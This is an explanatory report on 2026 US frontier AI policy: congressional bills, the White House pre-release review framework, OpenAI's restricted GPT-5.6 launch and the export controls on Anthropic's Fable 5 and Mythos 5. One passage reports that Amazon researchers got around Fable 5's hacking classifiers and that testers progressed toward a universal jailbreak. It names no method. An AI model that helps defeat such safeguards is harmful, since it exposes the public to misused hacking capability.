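| Secure AI Act | Mark Warner (D) | Access for the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release | Introduced |
| AI Safety Board bill | Mark Warner (D) | Government access 45 days before release; incident reports within 30 days or 72 hours | Cruz objected to passage |
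| AI Emergency Button Act | John Kennedy (R) | An emergency "kill switch" for AI | Paul objected to passage |
| Bipartisan draft | Senators from both parties | A duty of care for AI companies; power to block unsafe models; overrides state AI laws | Talks stalled in September |

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to make government access to new models compulsory. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the Secure AI Act would not require the government to approve a release or force a company to fix the problems that testers found. The bill would give the NSA no power to delay a model, even if it learned that the model was dangerous. Warner's later bill, which would create an AI Safety Board, more than doubled the notice period to 45 days. The maximum in Trump's voluntary review is 30 days.

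The bipartisan draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), and would have overridden state AI laws in return. The FRONTIER Act offers states a similar but narrower exchange.

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senators did not expect the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley bills to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

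### How two objections stopped two bills

Kennedy and Warner both tried unanimous consent, a procedure the Senate uses for much of its uncontroversial business. A senator asks the chamber to pass a bill without a debate or a recorded vote, and it passes only if no senator objects.

On 16 September 2026 Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass the AI Emergency Button Act, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) called this the latest failed attempt in Congress to advance AI legislation. About two weeks later Cruz blocked Warner's AI Safety Board bill, also by objecting. Warner promised to keep pushing for it, and the Senate passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the IRS (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after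 Republican objection*).

After either objection, Senate leaders could still have scheduled a normal vote on the bill, but that takes days of the chamber's time and usually requires 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate. With elections close, they had little reason to spend that time on a subject that divided both parties. The requests still helped their sponsors by forcing opponents to object in public.

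In September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described the bipartisan bill under negotiation as the most likely route to action that year, but reported that senators disagreed over how far to go. By 29 September, it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

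The House made no progress either. Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in asking House leaders to act immediately. But Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in technology had made an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive". The only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

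### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills come to a vote. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) think the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but they do not expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

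The FRONTIER Act and the Senate bills expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Cruz and Paul will still be able to object to requests for unanimous consent.

The Democrats' record in 2026 is only a rough guide to what they will do. Trahan co-wrote a bill that overrides state laws, but the party's AI commission in the House immediately opposed the earlier version. Warner has argued that the United States can make AI safer without losing the race with China, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). That argument may win over some Republicans, but it does not settle how much power the states should keep.

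Congressional oversight may change sooner than the law, because a committee chair can hold hearings and demand documents without the president's signature. The Center for American Progress urged the next Congress to investigate the export controls on Anthropic and the limited release of GPT-5.6 if the current one would not. It also wants any future power to restrict models to come with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overturn decisions.

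### One national rule or many state ones

Supporters of a national rule argue that a lab usually trains one model and offers it across the country, so the strictest large state can end up setting policy for people who have no vote there. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want to keep companies from facing different duties in each state. Federal officials also have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that state officials lack, and a federal order can stop a model nationwide.

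The patchwork of state laws on frontier safety is still fairly small. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared state and international rules and found that they use much the same methods, including published safety plans and risk assessments, but differ over what to govern. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will usually also meet California's 15-day deadline, unless the danger is imminent. Most new state AI laws concern other subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions about people. The FRONTIER Act would leave many of those laws in place, so it would reduce the patchwork companies face by less than its sponsors' argument suggests.

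Those who want states to remain free to regulate AI point out that state duties already exist, while federal ones might take years. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have a year after it became law to publish their safety frameworks. The largest would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed the first one able to take on a client. If the bill overrode state laws on the day it passed, companies could spend months with fewer duties than before. Some of the groups whose reactions Capitol Releases collected raised this concern. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of a worse outcome, in which a court strikes down the federal duties but leaves the ban on state laws in place.

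Federal enforcement would also depend on who held office. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary who wrote the rules, and an administration that disliked regulation could write weak ones. The sponsors partly addressed this concern by letting state attorneys general sue companies that broke the federal rules, though states would lose the power to write their own frontier safety duties.

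The sponsors also narrowed the bill's effect on state law. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave in place general laws, protections for children and rules for businesses that use AI. The word "new" could be disputed in court, because Trahan's office says the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, all of which predate the bill. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the revised bill, according to Capitol Releases.

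The strongest case for preemption depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. The 2025 moratorium included no replacement for them. The FRONTIER Act proposes audits, licensed verifiers and a federal power to suspend dangerous models. The most serious practical objection to the Act is that state laws could lapse before the federal duties begin, which its sponsors could resolve by keeping those laws in force until then.

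## Government review of models before release

While Congress debated these bills, the Trump administration set up its own process for examining frontier models before release. It did so because of one model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and chose not to sell to the public.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that let attackers break into a system). The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that the model could find them "better than all but the most skilled humans". Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating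 system and web browser.

A model like this helps attackers as much as defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Anthropic gave it to a small group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix their software before other models caught up. The company backed this programme, Project Glasswing, with $100 million in usage credits, according to *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026). By 2 June, Anthropic had added another 150 organisations.

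*Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about Mythos. The government now needed help from a company it was fighting in court over a Pentagon contract.

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself. The process Trump later ordered also gives some organisations early access to a model, but government officials help choose the organisations.

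### The cancelled signing and the cut from 90 days to 30

The administration first expanded its existing testing. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). White House cyber officials were also working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

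On 19 May the White House sent companies a draft executive order. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, under the draft, companies would voluntarily submit their strongest models for review at least 90 days before release and give operators of critical infrastructure early access. Fortune (2026) described the period as "up to" 90 days, so it is unclear whether 90 days was a minimum or a maximum.

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony while technology executives were on their way. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser, among the opponents. OpenAI reportedly supported the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) cites a source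 who said another worry was that a 90-day review might stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

The length of the review mattered because labs release models quickly. A Lawfare essay defending the draft cited a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. A lab that waited 90 days could see several competing models come out, especially from foreign developers and others outside the review.

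Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony on 2 June. It changed the review period to 30 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it.

### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the White House order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review. The NSA handles electronic spying and code-breaking, and CISA helps protect civilian networks.

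The agencies first had to establish a benchmark for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The benchmarking process is classified, so developers cannot reliably run it themselves, although the agencies may share their assessments. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had ordinary hacking skills would fall below the threshold.

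A developer can then ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order sets no deadline for this decision and provides no appeal.

If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The framework has to include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property, because officials would be handling some of the company's most valuable secrets. But the order does not list tests for officials to run, require the developer to fix problems that officials find, or let officials delay the release.

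The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The stated purposes are to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump mentioned rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. The order contains no criteria for choosing among applicants.

Section 3 of the order ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under a later section, the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that believed the NSA had wrongly designated its model could not sue under it.

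The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the agencies defined covered models too narrowly, or 30 days was too short. It also said that storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract hackers.

### What the 30 days run to

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to share the model with "other trusted partners", not with the public. Many news reports, including O'Brien's story for the Associated Press and an Axios newsletter, described the 30 days as a review before public release. Just Security pointed out the difference soon after the signing.

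Suppose a lab plans to give a new model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October. Officials could have it from 1 September. The order does not limit how long this trusted-partner stage can last, so the public might get the model two weeks after the banks, two months after, or never. The whole process can therefore take much longer than 30 days without violating the order.

### The secret framework

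The agencies finished the framework on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but would not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials went through it with staff from invited companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia staff also took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, but a source said there were only a handful of them.

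Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings and spoke to reporters anonymously. The firmest evidence comes from a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

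The government first responded with 132 pages in which almost everything was blacked out, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October it refused to release any part of another 30 records, but it had to supply an index describing each one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises that index.

| Subject | Details | Evidence |
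|---|---|---|
| The document | Seven pages, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | Government index |
| Who designates a model | The NSA director, using a classified benchmark | Executive order |
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; no clear definition of either term | Unnamed sources in Axios |
| Open-weight models | Exempt | Unnamed sources in Axios |
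| Security during review | High-security storage, limits on employees' access, detailed logs | Unnamed sources in Axios |
| Who reviews | Officials from several parts of the administration | Unnamed sources in Axios |
| Trusted partners | Officials wrote to labs naming partners cleared for early access; the names are secret | Government index |

If the sources are right, the framework may cover more than the order. The order defines a covered model by its cyber capabilities, but "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons or military planning. Without a clear definition, officials can apply the term more broadly to one company than to another.

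Protect Democracy's lawyers understand the limits on employee access to apply to the developer's own staff. Labs use their strongest models to write code and do research, so a month of restricted access could slow work on the next model as well as the release of the current one. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any serious problem they reveal.

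The exemption for open-weight models leaves a gap, because an open model as capable of hacking as a closed one would pose the same risk with fewer safeguards. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering whether to include open-weight models, the Daily Signal reported.

The government has also given inconsistent reasons for the secrecy. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. In August a White House official told Axios that just because things were unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). In October the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information and warned of "grave damage" from disclosure. Officials may have classified the framework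 between August and October, or the White House official may have been wrong. The government also claimed exemptions for internal deliberations and for information that companies share about cyber threats.

The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the exemptions applied.

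### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

Finding flaws is useful to defenders only if someone fixes them. When many organisations scan the same software with AI, they can report the same flaw repeatedly and overwhelm the people who have to repair it. In Section 2 of the order, Trump therefore told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the scanning, check that reported flaws were real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

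The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. It said Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking vulnerability reports, according to Inside Privacy. It did not name the participating companies or publish the terms on which they joined.

Gold Eagle could affect how useful the pre-release review is. If trusted partners use a new model to find thousands of software flaws, a few weeks' head start will help only if vendors can produce patches in that time and customers install them.

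The clearinghouse's legal footing is weak. Companies rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect them from lawsuits when they share information about threats, but that law lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. According to Protect Democracy, a senior official said that without the law "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The Senate passed an extension in August, but only until 11 December. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

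### The Commerce Department's part

The order gives the Commerce Department only a small formal role in the review. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must consult it through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, even though the centre was already testing models. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI took down its announcement of the May agreements soon after posting it because it was instructed to.

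The Commerce Department has done more in practice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June letter that led Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models, and later that month he led talks on access to advanced models at the G7 summit, Axios reported. The government's index also lists a letter from the department to an AI lab among the records naming trusted partners that officials had cleared. This evidence shows that Commerce helped communicate decisions about access, but not that it made them.

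Some conservatives would have preferred to rely on CAISI. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, backed a proposal by the policy analysts Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that labs give CAISI any model with substantially new capabilities a few weeks before release. The proposal would need no new legal authority and would keep the work in a civilian agency that can publish its findings, although CAISI had stopped publishing them by November. The NSA knows far more about hacking but works mostly in secret.

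### GPT-5.6, from preview to clearance

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process in June, five weeks before the framework was ready. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

On Wednesday 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would first release the model to a small group because the government had asked it to. He said this was the best way to reach a wide release quickly, a person familiar with the meeting told The Information. A source told Axios that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. The earliest of the government's withheld messages about trusted partners is dated the next day, 25 June.

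OpenAI launched the preview on 26 June. About 20 companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman wrote in a memo to employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI said publicly that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch, and that the government knew who the partners were. This describes a smaller government role than Altman's memo did, because the government could know who the partners were without approving them.

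Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. But Altman called the limited launch "bad news" on social media and said he had planned to open access to everyone. The company also wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*.

On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch (quoted by the Center for American Progress). The administration had published no standard for the model to meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials found a problem, OpenAI fixed one, or the delay made the launch any safer. The delay gave the first 20 companies almost two weeks with the model before their competitors could use it.

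### What is public about later reviews

The reviews appear to have continued after July. The government's index lists 28 messages to AI labs that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The latest is dated 17 September, ten weeks after officials reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for everyone, so at least one other model had probably reached the trusted-partner stage by then.

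The index does not list the labs or the models. The government says it must keep the partners secret because their names come from confidential customer lists, which suggests that the labs proposed partners from among their customers and officials then approved them.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 also went through a trusted-partner stage, but as part of restoring access after a shutdown, not as a review before release. When the Commerce Department began to ease its June restrictions, only an undisclosed group of approved organisations could use the model at first. Google agreed in May to let the Commerce Department test its models and attended the August briefing, but there is no public record of a Google model going through the new review.

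*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 13 October 2026) lists points about the framework that were still unsettled, including which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The charge of de facto licensing

Critics on the left and right accuse the administration of running a licensing system while denying that it has one. They argue that, after what happened to Anthropic in June, no company can safely refuse a request to delay a model.

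The left-leaning Center for American Progress worries mostly about abuse. In a piece also by Conner, it imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It does not claim that either has happened. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to a president restricting models in secret and without authority from Congress.

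Critics on the right made much the same complaint. On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". It argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. The James Madison Institute warned that any federal choke point would become a political tool for whoever held office next. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" but feared that the NSA director's discretion would let the government "weaponize" it against companies such as Anthropic.

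People who favour stronger safety rules also object. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing, because officials had acted after a model's release and without a formal test or an agreed threshold. A licensing law would normally set out what an applicant must prove, how long the agency has to decide and how to appeal, but companies have none of these protections under the current system.

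*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the framework hurts competition because the large companies that attended the August briefing have seen the rules, while most open-source developers and smaller labs have not. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. Smaller labs with less advanced models will probably escape the review, so the disadvantage will matter most when one of them builds a model advanced enough to qualify for review and has to learn the rules late.

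The White House gave its main reply on social media the day Trump signed the order. It wrote, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and said that such oversight would be overreach and would harm free speech and innovation. Together with the order's clause against licensing, this amounts to a claim that the government does not approve releases. But the White House denied only that the government oversees every model, which few critics allege. Three weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The White House has not publicly answered the criticism in detail since its statement.

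The Lawfare essay, written after Trump shelved the first draft, defended the policy. It conceded that letting officials help choose trusted partners would allow them to "pick winners and losers", and that a voluntary scheme could become a model for a mandatory one. It judged these drawbacks acceptable because the cyber threat was serious.

The GPT-5.6 release supports the critics on one important point, because OpenAI delayed a launch it wanted until officials agreed. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have refused. No company is publicly known to have turned down such a request, so nobody has seen how the administration would respond to a refusal. If a lab released a covered model without review and suffered no consequences, that would be strong evidence that the system is voluntary.

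### Whether any statute would support a mandatory review

The government needs little legal authority to accept a model that a company volunteers for testing, but much more to forbid a release. To penalise companies for skipping the review, officials would have to identify a law allowing it, and Trump's order names none.

The Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rule, is one possible legal basis for blocking a model's release. But the power to require information about a model does not include the power to block it.

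Export control law goes further, because it lets the government forbid unlicensed exports. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether it covers ordinary use of a hosted model. A user who receives an answer never sees the model's weights or code, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. The department could reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation). Even if a court accepted this argument, export law would not cover a release limited to Americans. It could block a release to everyone only if the company had no way to separate foreign users from American ones.

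The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a sanctions law, lets presidents restrict many dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, and the Treasury has already used it to stop some cloud services to Russia. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from the Act, and a developer could argue that the exemption covers a model's answers.

Courts would probably read all these laws narrowly. Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a new power of great economic and political importance, and control over the release of frontier models would be a strong example of such a power. A new statute could provide that authorisation, though a developer might still argue that a ban on release violated its freedom of speech. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would supply part of the missing authority,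 but the Act would not require government approval for every model before release.

Protect Democracy also asked the government to identify the legal authority for its current framework. The government pointed to one record, a 24 May draft of the executive order that Trump signed nine days later. The draft includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. The government has withheld all seven pages of the draft.

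## The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models

The administration has used its legal powers to restrict access to frontier models once, under export law rather than the review order that Trump had signed ten days earlier. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic three letters. The first barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the second let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and the third lifted the controls on both models.

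### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It said at the launch that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers detected requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 did not have the block on hacking, and Anthropic at first limited it to its partners in Project Glasswing.

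The safety of Fable 5 therefore depended heavily on its classifiers. Anyone who fully defeated them would gain Mythos 5's hacking abilities, and Anthropic said at the launch that it probably could not rule this out. Outside testers had not found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test.

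It is unclear how far the government had agreed to the release. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials the release date several times and they had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Two days later, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic made the stronger claim that it had received explicit approval.

The administration and Anthropic had already fallen out over who was using the earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article that draws partly on The Washington Post, reports that one of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House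 told Axios that it first threatened export controls over this case. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off the Korean firm when asked, without any such threat. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

### The letter of 12 June

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, set off the crisis. Its researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable 5 for hacking. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

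An Anthropic source told Axios that the government telephoned the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, saying there was a national security threat but giving no details. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

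Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

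HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists four kinds of act that now needed a licence:

- sending a model out of the United States
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- transferring it within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States

The last of these is a deemed export, which counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If Anthropic gave controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in Ohio, the law would treat that as an export to Canada. Foreign persons include companies incorporated abroad but not US citizens or permanent residents. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign staff, including people on work visas.

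BIS had sent such letters before, but about narrower transactions. In 2025 it wrote to Nvidia about exports of certain products to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The letter to Anthropic covered every country and every foreign customer, a breadth that Just Security called unprecedented.

### Why Americans lost access too

Americans in the United States needed no licence to use either model. Anthropic still switched both off for everyone because Lutnick's requirement took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

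Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because foreign students, visitors and workers inside the United States would have kept their access. Business customers made compliance even harder. When a bank builds a service through Anthropic's API, Anthropic receives requests from the bank's software and may not know who typed them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that developers and their customers now have to consider internal controls for checking who their users are.

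Transformer argued that officials wanted the models off the market for everyone, and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting them down. The telephone call supports this reading, because officials demanded that Anthropic remove both models and made no exception for Americans. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, also wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Export law let Lutnick bring about the withdrawal that officials had failed to get by asking, though neither account establishes that he knew how Anthropic would respond.

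### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington within two days, and the two sides negotiated for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The government has not published the list, but it contained more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

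Lutnick left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged. He also reserved the right to alter the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. An organisation that depended on Mythos 5 could therefore lose access again without doing anything wrong.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted, as it always had, and continued to work with the government on which American and foreign partners to add.

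The table shows how the letters apply to four users. The utility is on Lutnick's list, the engineer and the Anthropic employee are not US permanent residents, and the German company is not on the list.

| User | Model | After 12 June | After 26 June | After 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen at the listed US utility | Mythos 5 | No licence needed, but switched off | Yes | Yes |
| | Fable 5 | No licence needed, but switched off | No licence needed, but switched off | Yes, from 1 July |
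| The utility's Canadian engineer | Mythos 5 | Licence needed | Yes | Yes |
| | Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed | Yes, from 1 July |
| Foreign Anthropic employee | Mythos 5 | Licence needed | Yes | Yes |
| | Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed | Yes |
| German manufacturer | Mythos 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence needed, but Anthropic must admit it as a partner |
| | Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed | Yes, from 1 July |

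Oddly, the second letter meant that for four days the Canadian engineer could use Mythos 5, which had no safeguards against hacking, but not Fable 5, which had them. This makes sense if officials were relying on knowing who the users were, since a listed utility, unlike an anonymous member of the public, has an address and a security department.

The exemption for Anthropic's staff solved a more immediate problem. On 15 June, Rozenshtein (2026) had warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on the model could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix it.

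### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It is useful when a new technology is not yet on the ordinary control lists. According to HEAL Security, the department had never used it against a commercially available AI model.

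The second, Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or serve a military-intelligence purpose. These terms refer to particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The section applies only to items already covered by the export regulations, so the government also had to show that a model is such an item.

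Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made the best early case for the government and called its authority plausible. He distinguished three things officials might be trying to control. The law most easily covers model weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would affect few people outside the company.

The model's answers are another possibility. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use other controlled items. Some hacking software is controlled, so an answer that explains how to build it might count as technology, and a user who reads that answer has plainly received it. Rozenshtein thought this argument might cover particular dangerous answers. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block such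 answers.

General access to the model is the hardest of the three to bring under export law, and it is what the letter restricted.

### Is a model "technology"?

Lutnick named the two models as the controlled items. Mayer Brown wrote that this would be the first time the department had treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Under the legal definition, technology must be information needed for some other item, and Lutnick did not name one. The definition does include the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, before large language models existed.

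The government could argue that a model contains a great deal of information about hacking and that Congress wrote Section 4817 for unforeseen technologies, which is a reasonable account of the law's purpose. But computer security textbooks also contain such information, and the regulations generally exempt material that is already widely available. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have been able to use the exemption for widely distributed software.

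Four House members, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. One was Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, the four asked whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said Section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence and whether the department had tested every lab's models against the same standard.

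### Is remote use an export?

Even if a model is controlled technology, Anthropic needed a licence only to export or release it. BIS had long advised that remote use of software was not an export, and a person who asks Fable 5 a question never receives the model itself.

The government's best counterargument is the risk of distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities from its answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign labs of doing this, and it had built classifiers into Fable 5 to detect it.

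Harvard Law Review responded by comparing a model's answers to object code in older software law. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people mostly cannot read. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, much as a rival lab can work backwards from a model's answers. Yet the deemed-export rule covers source code and expressly excludes object code. The government would therefore have to explain why the chance of slow and difficult reconstruction makes a chatbot's answers a deemed export when it does not make object code one.

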